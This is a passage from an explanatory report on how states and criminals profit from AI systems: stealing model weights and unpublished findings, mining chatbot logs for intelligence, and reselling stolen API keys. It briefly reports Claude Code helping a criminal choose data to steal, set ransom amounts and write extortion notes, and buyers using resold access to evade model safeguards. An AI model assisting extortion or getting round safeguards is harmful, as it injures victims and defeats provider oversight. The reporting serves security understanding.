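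On 20 August a federal judge acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but upheld the trade-secret conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the remaining conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese start-ups.

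The case shows how a state might benefit from a theft it never ordered. A government that offers money and status to people who bring home useful technology gives them a reason to take it from an employer, and it doesn't even have to know what they took.

A second case is still open. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October 2026 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported that month in *OpenAI employee arrested...*. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, according to a November report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. The accusation alone does not implicate a foreign state. If the accusation is true, the aim was to hear executives' conversations, which could include plans and doubts that nobody had written down.

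### Is it worth stealing the weights?

In 2024 RAND treated the theft of model weights as a serious danger. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and concluded that developers could not yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, the highest of RAND's five classes of attacker. They also concluded that the necessary defences might take five years to build. They found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently.

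Since then, governments and companies have published a good deal about distillation and very little about stolen weights. Capable thieves exist. Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike ranked China-linked hackers as the biggest espionage threat to technology firms. A successful theft could remain secret, but a state also has good reasons not to steal weights.

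One reason for a state not to steal a model is that it can download one nearly as good. The best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and most of them are Chinese. A Chinese agency that stole the weights of a model already on sale would take a large risk for a lead of a few months over the models its own country's companies give away. A poorer state without an AI industry could use the same free models.

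Distillation is another alternative. It needs no break-in, and the penalty for getting caught has usually been a closed account. But it gives a weaker result than the original weights, and providers can make it less effective. The three agencies advised American companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly, so that they are less useful for training. If such defences work, states will have more reason to steal the weights instead.

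Weights are also bulky, and RAND expected this to make theft easier to notice, since terabytes leaving a data centre can stand out more than a few documents. That protection is shrinking, because *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights can be compressed into much less space than developers had assumed.

Then there is the question of how long a stolen model stays valuable. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the fall is steady, the time it takes for the cost to halve is

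12 months × ln 2 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

Work that costs $1 million with today's models would cost about $280,000 in six months, $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two years. Some abilities get cheaper even faster. Epoch AI found that, in less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

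These figures measure the cost of using a model, and the cost of training one may fall at a different rate. If a thief's only alternative is to train an equally good model, stealing one saves the whole cost of training. But someone soon releases an open model of the same standard, and the stolen copy then saves the thief little, because nobody has to train a model to get those abilities.

Models lose their value quickly, which affects what kind of theft makes sense. RAND assumed that a leading state service would have a year to carry out a standard operation. The best model at the start of that year would have lost most of its value by the end. A patient service would therefore want either lasting access to the developer's systems, so that it could take each new model as it appeared, or the research behind the models.

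States have the most reason to steal models that developers keep to themselves. The leading American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. A rival cannot distil a model without being able to query it, and there may be no open equivalent for some time. For an intelligence service, a few months with such a model could be enough to justify the theft, particularly if the model were good at finding flaws in other countries' software. That time would be worth much less to a company that had to build a product and win customers first.

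### Findings that nobody has published

AI companies also hold discoveries their models have made. Some would be useful to a spy even without the model, and may fill only a few pages.

Cryptography is the clearest example of research a state might want to steal. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) says that the companies had told the US government about weaknesses they had found, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks.

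An intelligence service that learned of a serious weakness before anyone fixed it might be able to read messages it could previously only store. It would also know which of its own codes to replace. Both advantages depend on secrecy, because other governments would change their systems once they knew about the weakness. It is unclear how much these findings would help, because the companies have not released them.

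Software flaws are a more ordinary target, and there are far more of them. AI models now find flaws faster than people repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and another 4,866 that it had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

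The technical details of the rest would give a thief a list of possible ways into other organisations' computers. Many would probably be useless for spying, because the flaw is minor or few people run the software. Each one also loses much of its value when the maintainers publish a fix, though it still works against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. A thief could steal the reports from either the AI company or the maintainers, since both have them.

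Spies would want these findings for what they could do with them, but this is an inference. Nobody has reported a theft of the restricted cryptographic work or the details of unrepaired flaws from an AI company.

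## What would a spy learn from the questions people ask an AI?

On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers had broken into a computer network that the CIA and at least two other American spy agencies use to study unclassified material. The Straits Times' reprint of the story, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), names the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The network helps analysts find intelligence in public sources. Such work draws on the internet, commercial satellites and private data brokers, according to Jonathan Cooper's *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says* (2026).

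Officials have confirmed little. According to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026), a CIA official acknowledged "a disruption to an unclassified network" and said the problem was over and had not affected classified systems. An ODNI official said there had been no disruption to critical capabilities. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), an unnamed source described the exposure as limited.

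Backus and Miller (2026) wrote in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech* that it was unclear who the hackers were or what information they had reached. The Straits Times reported that some early signs pointed to China, including the apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer released in 2026. The use of Artex is weak evidence of Chinese involvement, because anyone has been able to get the tool since July and researchers have linked it to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide. It is also unknown whether the hackers copied any record of what analysts had searched for.

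The breached network may not be an AI system. Neither the *New York Times* nor the Associated Press named it or described it as using AI. The case is relevant because analysts put questions to the network, as they would to a chatbot. The CIA has an AI tool for the same kind of work, called Osiris, which uses a large language model to summarise open-source material and answer questions about it, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts in 18 agencies were using Osiris by May 2024.

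Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that the questions were the valuable part. He argued that a rival who can see what analysts search for and which topics they follow gets a good idea of American intelligence priorities and blind spots without touching a classified file. Bernstein commented as an outsider and did not claim to know what the hackers took. This is a plausible reason to break into a store of mostly public data, but it isn't evidence of why these hackers did it.

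### Questions and answers

Suppose an intelligence analyst is studying a foreign port and puts four questions to an AI assistant. Anyone could look up the answers, but a spy who read the questions would learn something about the analyst's work:

| Question | Where the answer is | What a spy could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the cranes lift a 60-tonne vehicle? | The port's website | The analyst is working on shipments of tanks |
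| How deep is the harbour at low tide? | Nautical charts | The analyst does not know whether large ships can dock |
| Who owns the company that pilots ships into the port? | A company register | The analyst suspects the owner of something |
| How quickly could the port reopen after an explosion? | Studies of past accidents | The analyst fears an attack or an accident |

A spy would learn much less from the documents an analyst read than from the questions the analyst asked. A chart of a harbour contains dozens of facts, and the spy would not know which one the analyst needed.

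A chatbot log keeps the whole conversation in order, and it usually reveals more than a web search because people explain what they want. A search might be four words long, but someone who wants a good answer from a chatbot may describe the project, paste in a draft, correct a misunderstanding and then ask about the part that still worries them.

Bernstein's point about priorities is more convincing than his point about blind spots. If hundreds of analysts suddenly start asking about the same port, their agency is probably interested in it. But if nobody asks about another port, the agency may have overlooked it, or its analysts may be asking about it on a classified network. A spy would need to see nearly all of the agency's questions to know which.

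In a February 2026 report on misuse of its models, OpenAI described a case that shows how much one account can reveal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. The user had also asked for help with a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but a later request to edit a report suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI's investigators matched some of the user's descriptions to real activity online. OpenAI could read the conversations because it ran the service, but a thief who copied the log could have read the same plans.

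A spy would learn little from some officials' chat logs. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. A foreign intelligence service would have learned what he was thinking about and where he needed help, but it could have guessed most of that from his job.

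### Identifying the person behind the questions

Removing names from a log does not make it anonymous. In August 2006 the American internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people for researchers to study. AOL had replaced each name with a number, but within days Michael Barbaro and Tom Zeller of the *New York Times* identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, several people called Arnold and homes sold in a nearby housing development. She confirmed to the reporters that the searches were hers.

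The AOL data contained only about 30 searches per person on average, covering three months. People could still be identified because each clue ruled out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose a thief has a log without names from an organisation with three million staff. A question about parking at a particular base narrows the candidates to the 6,000 people who work there. If one in 100 of them does the job the user describes, about 60 remain. If one in 60 of those has a child starting at the school the user mentions, about one remains. Real clues often overlap, so the thief might need a few more.

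Arnold's searches also show that a log can mislead. She had looked up hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder, so a spy might have concluded that she was ill and planned to exploit it. But she told the reporters that she often researched medical conditions for her friends.

### The mosaic argument

American lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that pieces of information with little value on their own can become sensitive when combined. The legal scholar David Pozen traced its history in a 2005 article, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*. US agencies have used the theory in court to withhold records that look harmless, arguing that a foreign intelligence service might already have the other pieces. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the government refused to publish the names of people it had detained, arguing that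 a full list could help terrorists work out how the investigation was proceeding. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2003.

Pozen criticized how agencies used the theory. An agency can say that almost any fact might complete somebody's picture, and a judge can't easily show that the agency is wrong without knowing what an enemy already has. Taken far enough, the argument would justify keeping everything secret, including records the public needs to hold the government to account. Pozen wanted judges to examine these claims more closely and ask agencies to be specific.

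That standard also makes sense for stolen prompts. Someone who considers a log dangerous should be able to name the pieces that fit together and the conclusion a spy could draw from them, rather than say only that it might be useful to somebody.

The 2015 theft from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) meets that standard. OPM kept the files of people who had applied for security clearances. The application form asked about past addresses, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and some kinds of psychological treatment. The thieves took background records on 21.5 million people. Of these, 19.7 million had applied for a background check, and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The thieves also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints.

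In September 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had withdrawn several officers from the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution after the theft of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM's files covered State Department employees, while the CIA kept its own officers' files separately. China could therefore compare the stolen files with a list of the embassy's staff, and anyone who claimed to be a diplomat but had no file would look suspicious. The list was fairly harmless by itself, and the stolen files did not name the CIA's officers, but together they could have exposed some of those officers.

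OPM's files were also much better organised than a chatbot log. Everyone had answered the same questions, investigators had checked many of the answers, and lying on the form was a crime. A spy could sort the files by debt or by relatives abroad. A chatbot log is patchy and unchecked, but it can show what somebody was worried about last night, while a clearance form may be several years old.

Language models make this kind of sorting much easier. To find a pattern in millions of conversations, an intelligence service once needed either a large staff or a good idea of which words to search for. Now it can have a model read each conversation and note the user's likely job, location and concerns. The service can then assemble a mosaic with fewer people, though an analyst still has to check the model's guesses.

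### What officials and soldiers type

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, may have one of the logs of AI questions most attractive to a spy. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform with a special version of Google's Gemini, and later added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article from the Air Force's Personnel Center. The department went from 80,000 AI users that December to 1.5 million by June 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that more than two million people used the platform in a single week in September.

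GenAI.mil accepts uploaded files, searches them when it answers and keeps users' chat histories, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). By May 2026 it had 1.3 million users and had processed more than 57 million prompts, or about 44 per user. If each prompt and its answer take up five kilobytes, all of them would total about 285 gigabytes and fit on a laptop, not counting the uploaded files.

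A thief could also afford to have a model read the whole log. Five kilobytes of English is roughly 1,250 tokens, so the log would come to about 71 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading it once would cost about $71,000, far less than the $10 million that RAND allowed for a standard operation by a leading state service.

None of this material should be classified. The Department of War has certified the platform's tools for controlled unclassified information, which the government must protect although it is not secret, such as personnel records, some contract details and technical data about military equipment. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), officials have also used the platform to write reports to Congress. Congress may eventually publish such a report, but a log could contain earlier drafts and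 an official's instructions about what to leave out.

An executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009 let US officials classify a collection of unclassified items if it revealed a sensitive connection that the separate items did not. That rule is hard to apply to a chat platform, because the collection grows with every question and no single user sees all of it. For example, a supply clerk might ask how to store a certain battery in extreme cold, while a medic at another base asks about frostbite and a personnel officer asks about extra pay for Arctic service. Together, these routine questions could suggest a deployment.

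*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's military version keeps data within its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on that data. This should prevent a public model from memorising a soldier's questions. But the chat histories still exist, and someone with a soldier's login might be able to read them. No theft of GenAI.mil's chat histories is publicly known.

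Officials also use public chatbots that their governments do not control. In January 2026 *Politico* reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting head of America's cyber security agency, CISA, had uploaded contract documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents were unclassified but marked for official use only, and the uploads set off automatic security warnings. CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT and that his use was short and limited. In Australia, the state of New South Wales disclosed in October 2025 that a former contractor had uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet about applicants to a flood-recovery programme. The state estimated that the spreadsheet contained details of up to 3,000 people.

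Both cases show that material can reach a provider's computers even when an organisation has rules against it. An intelligence service may find it easier to get the material there than from the government itself, though neither case involved a known theft by a spy.

The next step could be to train models on classified data. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies do this in secure facilities, for military versions of their models. The name of a long-running operation might appear in hundreds of reports, so a model trained on them could memorise it, as smaller models memorised the repeated secrets that Noor and colleagues planted. The model's weights would need the same protection as the documents. Its conversation log would be even more sensitive, because users could ask openly about subjects they have to avoid on GenAI.mil.

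### Choosing and tracking a target

Intelligence services recruit people who have access to something useful and a reason to hand it over. A conversation log can reveal both. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise a missile contract probably has access to missile contracts. If the same person asks how to pay off a gambling debt, or how to appeal against an unfair performance review, a recruiter knows whether to offer money or sympathy. The recruiter could also take up a hobby the target has mentioned.

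Personal messages are a small share of what people type to an AI, but heavy users send many of them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists, found that 1.9% of messages from ordinary consumer accounts were about relationships and personal reflection. At that rate, someone who sends ten messages a day would send about 70 of these a year. The share is presumably lower on a work platform such as GenAI.mil, so a spy looking for recruits would learn more about a soldier's private life from the soldier's personal account.

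An intelligence service can also use a chat log to pressure someone. Criminals use embarrassing information to demand money, but a spy is more likely to want documents or continuing access. If someone asked a chatbot how to hide drug use from a security-clearance investigator, a spy with the log could threaten to reveal both the drug use and the attempt to hide it. The threat works only if the person has more to lose from exposure than from reporting the spy.

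A spy can track someone with less intimate material. Users ask about flights, hotels and restaurants before they travel, and a provider may record the time and internet address of each request. A government tracking an exiled critic could learn where the critic is going and whom they plan to meet. If the critic uses the assistant to prepare for an interview or draft an article, the government could also learn what the critic is about to say.

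These uses are reasonable inferences from how spies already work. A Chinese laboratory has opened links from prompts, but there is no well-documented public case of an intelligence service using a stolen chatbot log to recruit or blackmail someone. Such cases would rarely become public, since the service and the target both have reasons to keep quiet. The OPM files are the better precedent, though the public knows more about what the thieves took than about how anyone used it.

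### When a state can simply demand the log

A government doesn't need to steal logs from a company it can order to hand them over. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far that duty goes, but a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a demand from the Ministry of State Security. DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy in early 2025 that it stored users' information on servers in China, and several governments, including Australia's and Taiwan's, banned its service from official devices. The concern applies to DeepSeek's own app and website, but an organisation that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on its own machines does not have to send its prompts to the company.

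The United States has similar powers over American providers, though its courts are more involved. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to comply with valid legal demands for data they control, even if they store it abroad. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described the PRISM programme, through which the National Security Agency (NSA) obtained foreigners' communications from Google, Microsoft and other companies under American surveillance law. A European ministry that uses an American chatbot therefore has to consider American intelligence as well as foreign hackers.

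Courts can also stop a provider from deleting conversations, even if it has promised to delete them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September. In November, a judge ordered the company to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted the conversations as evidence for the copyright case, and the court restricted how they could use them.

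Zero data retention offers more protection, because a provider can't hand over conversations it never stored. It works best against demands for old records, since a government with sufficient legal powers might still order the provider to start recording a particular user.

For a spy, a legal demand is easier and more reliable than a break-in. The provider can search by name, supply the complete history and explain how to read it. The main drawback is that some of the provider's staff learn whom the government is interested in. The demand may also leave a record that a court or journalist could find, and it works only on companies the government has power over. China can't order the CIA to hand over its analysts' searches, and it would struggle to force OpenAI to disclose an American official's conversations. It would have to steal those, or rely on the official using a Chinese app.

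Even a state with legal access may prefer to take the data secretly. Another set of Snowden's documents described how the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The NSA could already demand data from both companies through PRISM. Tapping the links gave the agency much more data, and it did not have to tell the companies whose messages it wanted.

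## How do criminals make money from stolen AI accounts and keys?

Criminals mostly make money from stolen AI accounts by selling cheap access to the models. The provider bills the victim at full price, while the thief's customers pay a fraction of it. A stolen account can also expose its owner's conversations, but there is much better evidence that buyers pay for the computing than for the conversations.

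### From an infected computer to a buyer

The trade often starts when someone downloads software that contains malware. Okta, a login-software company, examined a case in which someone in Israel installed a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*. A hidden infostealer copied data from their browser, including a ChatGPT session. Criminals call the bundle of data from one infected computer a log, which is different from a conversation log. They sell access to logs by weekly or monthly subscription and give some away as advertising.

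On 2 August 2026, a free batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected machines appeared on Telegram. Okta analysed it and found 561 login tokens for Anthropic, from 404 of the machines. Only 164 of the tokens had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for AI services, or about one for every 245 machines.

Software can pick out the AI accounts in the logs, so a buyer doesn't have to search by hand. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that some sellers also offer "checkers", programs that test whether a stolen session still works. Thieves can try a new key within seconds, as researchers have seen with decoys.

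Criminals steal keys with infostealers on home computers, but also by hiding malicious code in software that developers install. One group that does this, TeamPCP, sells the stolen credentials directly or works with ransomware and extortion groups, according to Google's researchers cited in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

Other thieves look for places that store many keys together. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes attacks on LiteLLM, a program that connects a company to several AI providers and can hold its keys for all of them. Attackers began exploiting a flaw in it within 36 hours. Sophos also found criminals trading keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok through brokers.

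### Why a new password may not help

A browser sends its session token with every request, so a thief who copies the token into another browser looks like a user who has already logged in.

Changing the password affects future logins, so it stops a thief with a stolen token only if the website also cancels open sessions, and some websites don't. Otherwise the token works until it expires or someone revokes it. Many tokens last less than an hour, but the browser may also hold a longer-lived token that it uses to get new ones. An ordinary API key may have no expiry date.

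In August 2026 Anthropic dealt with a wave of Claude session thefts. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that someone had begun extracting Claude sessions from data stolen by infostealer malware and using up the owners' paid allowances. Some users saw their usage limits refill and then drain while they weren't using Claude. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised.

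A thief can use the card saved on a stolen account to spend more than the monthly allowance. Some accounts buy extra usage automatically when they run out, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* describes thieves who charged gift subscriptions to the victim's card.

Even ending every session is only a temporary fix if the computer is still infected, because the infostealer can copy the next one, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*. A newer defence ties each session to one device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. Chrome has supported this on Windows since March 2026, but it only works on websites that also support it.

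### What "80,000 organisations" means

In September 2026 the security company SOCRadar reported finding AI logins from more than 80,000 organisations in infostealer logs. It had analysed over a million records connected with AI services, according to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* ("ChatGPT has become a corporate leak"). The 80,000 are company internet domains linked to the stolen passwords and sessions. One employee's infected laptop could be enough to put a company on the list, even if nobody broke into the company's network.

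SOCRadar looked more closely at 482 large companies and found 5,434 records belonging to about 1,500 work email addresses, or roughly three addresses per company. Of these companies, 295 had appeared in the logs within the previous 90 days. Logins for ChatGPT or other OpenAI services turned up for 358 of the 482. SOCRadar attributed this to ChatGPT's wide use, including through accounts employers don't control, and not to a weakness in the service. Because SOCRadar chose the companies, these figures can't show what share of all companies is affected.

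Large counts of stolen logins can also overstate how many are usable. IBM counted 300,000 stolen ChatGPT logins in 2025, according to IT Brew (2026), but IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) noted that the chatbot logins IBM had seen on underground markets no longer worked. AI accounts are a small part of what infostealers collect. SpyCloud's *2026 Identity Exposure Report* (2026) counted 6.2 million stolen AI logins and session cookies, compared with 8.6 billion stolen cookies of all kinds.

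### LLMjacking becomes a business

In 2024, the cloud-security company Sysdig reported that thieves were using stolen cloud logins to access other people's AI models, an attack it called LLMjacking. It estimated that an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

In a campaign that Pillar Security tracked and named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, criminals searched for poorly protected AI systems, tested them and resold the access. By early 2026, customers could buy it through a website called silver.inc, which offered models from more than 30 providers and accepted PayPal, according to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*.

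CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* describes a May 2026 case in which a thief with access to a company's cloud account tried to use the AI models available through it. The requests failed, and one error message indicated that nobody had filled in a form the cloud service required. The thief gained administrator access, probably submitted the form, and then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. After that, the service's rate limits reduced the traffic to a very low level.

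The missing form suggests that the company had not been using at least some of these models. A stolen cloud account can therefore be valuable to an AI reseller even if its owner opened it for something other than AI.

CrowdStrike thought most of the requests probably came from a reseller's customers, because the requests varied in length, went to many models and regions, and produced a wide range of errors. The thief also sent very short messages, mostly to one model, which looked like automatic checks that the service was still working. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits a resale service much better than one person using the models for their own work.

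CrowdStrike did not say how much the two minutes cost. If every request had succeeded and cost one cent, the bill would have been about $2,000. The real bill may have been lower, since some requests failed.

### What customers pay

Resellers sell access at large discounts. Kirk found it at 70–90% below normal subscription prices, and silver.inc charged 40–60% less than the official rate. Poison Claude charged 85–95% less than the official price per token, according to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*. The service had 872 active users.

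Cheap access isn't always stolen. Poison Claude said it used the free credits that Amazon gives new cloud customers, which it collected across many accounts. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found resellers abusing free trials and unprotected customer-support bots, and sometimes using stolen credit cards.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts more emphasis on stolen keys. It argues that resellers can't profit by buying access at full price and selling it at a discount, so many turn to theft. Resellers can also avoid paying full price by using free credits, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the market depends on stolen keys. But Unit 42 has handled cases in which criminals added stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly $1 million in charges.

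A stolen account may also be worth less because it could stop working at any time. One seller asked $40 for a newly created account with an AI video service and claimed it would last longer than a hacked one. The offer was a scam, but the pitch suggests customers worry about losing access.

Customers also use this grey market for reasons other than price. Some live in countries where the provider doesn't offer its models, and Chinese companies accused of distillation have used the same market. Others want to hide who they are or avoid a model's safeguards.

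Safeguards were central to the best-known legal action against resellers. The Record reports that Microsoft filed a civil suit in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft accused ten unnamed people of using stolen Microsoft API keys to sell access to OpenAI models on its cloud service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) later identified four defendants, and CyberScoop reported that the main participants were in Iran, China, Vietnam and the United Kingdom. Microsoft said that customers had used the resold access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent, which they could not have bought from Microsoft.

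### How much one key can earn

A simple sum gives a reseller's income from a stolen key:

income = official price of the computing used per hour × share of that price customers pay × hours until someone cancels the key

Suppose a reseller's customers use $200 of computing an hour at the official price but pay only 20% of that, and the stolen key works for 50 hours. The reseller takes in $200 × 0.20 × 50 = $2,000, while the victim's bill is $10,000. The reseller still has to pay for the key and run the service.

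Doubling any of the three terms doubles the income, so the most important one is the one that can vary most. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the other two as in the example:

| Term | Low value | High value | Reseller's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of official price | 5% | 60% | $500 to $6,000 |
| Hours until cancellation | 1 | 500 | $40 to $20,000 |
| Computing used per hour | $1 | $10,000 | $10 to $100,000 |

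The values for time and computing are assumptions, but the highest rate of use, $10,000 an hour, is realistic for a large reseller. That rate comes to $240,000 a day, and Unit 42 says resale services can run up hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees a day. A reseller might need several keys and many customers to reach it.

A thief's earnings therefore depend mostly on how much computing the key can buy, which the owner can limit. With a spending cap of $1,000, the reseller in the example could earn at most $200, even if nobody cancelled the key for a year. Fast cancellation matters much more when there is no cap. The May 2026 thief hit a rate limit within minutes, so they would have earned little more by keeping the key longer.

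A reseller charging 20% of the official price would have earned just under $200,000 from the nearly $1 million in charges that Unit 42 describes. The same reseller would have earned $5,000 from the unexpected $25,000 bill that, according to Kirk, a software architect received. Anthropic refunded some of its customers, but Unit 42 says that organisations whose keys are stolen usually have little chance of getting their money back.

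A thief with a stolen cloud account could mine cryptocurrency instead. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) describes one operation whose wallet had received about $41,000 in Monero. Miners don't have to find customers or offer them a discount, but they need computers that can run their own software, which an API key for a chatbot doesn't provide.

### Computing or conversations

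A stolen API key lets a thief's program send new requests, possibly thousands of dollars' worth, but it doesn't normally give access to the owner's chat history. A stolen login session on a chatbot's website can give access to that history, but the subscription limits how much computing the thief can use. A reseller who sold a $30 monthly subscription at 70–90% off would get only $3 to $9.

Buyers clearly pay for computing. Resellers advertise prices per token, per request or per month, and the thieves who hijacked Claude accounts used up the accounts' usage allowances. In Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that criminals also use stolen accounts so that their victims pay for the AI used in attacks.

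The argument that criminals value the conversations in stolen accounts is mostly about what a thief could do with them. Ryan Anschutz of IBM told IT Brew that an intruder could sit in a company's AI account and watch what it was developing. The security company Group-IB gave a similar warning in 2023, when it found saved ChatGPT logins on 101,134 infected devices, according to TechTarget's *ChatGPT users at risk for credential theft*. Neither example shows anyone paying extra for an account because of its chat history. Advertised prices can't rule out that buyers use the history, since a buyer could read it without telling the seller.

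There is some evidence that resellers sell their own customers' prompts. They can see everything these customers send, and Okta cites a report by the newsletter ChinaTalk that selling the prompts is an important source of extra income. These prompts come from people who chose to use the reseller, not from the owners of hijacked accounts.

A reseller would probably pay more for an uncapped API key from an engineer at the 5,000-person firm than for the sales manager's session. The manager's conversations could be worth far more to a competitor, but the thief would first have to notice what was in them and find a competitor to buy them.

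## How do criminals make money from stolen conversations, documents and training data?

The easiest buyer to find for the sales manager's conversations is the firm they came from. Criminals have extorted companies over stolen documents for years, and some companies pay. There is much less evidence that anyone makes money from stolen AI conversations. The clearest case of a regular trade in them involves browser extensions that disclosed the trade in their privacy policy.

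### Extorting the company

Backups make locking a company's files less effective as a threat, so many ransomware groups now also threaten to publish stolen copies, and some steal data without locking anything. A company or insurer that pays is trying to avoid lawsuits, fines and lost customers, but it gets only a promise that the data won't be published, because the criminals can keep a copy. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for their victims, reported that 19% of victims paid in the third quarter of 2025 when criminals stole data without locking files.

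In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped choose what to copy, analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Anthropic's mock-up of the plans Claude drew up compared extorting the victim organisation, selling its data, and extorting its donors one by one.

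Anthropic gave the size of the demands but not what the criminal earned. At the payment rate Coveware reported, about three of the 17 victims would have paid. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI to sort stolen documents, but weak evidence about AI systems as targets, because the documents came from ordinary computer networks.

A company's AI conversations could make a threat more frightening, for instance if a lawyer had asked an assistant how bad a product's defects would look in court. The conversations might also leak from another company's systems. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the inference provider Fireworks AI disclosed its second security incident, which exposed customer data and some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking app. A thief with such conversations could threaten the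 provider, the app's maker or the app's customers.

### Blackmailing people one at a time

Many people would pay more to keep a secret than to get their files back. But someone has to find the secret first, and reading one person's mail can take hours. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that this is why criminals have had to choose between studying a few rich victims closely and treating millions of victims alike. They use a simple formula:

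value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and writing the attack

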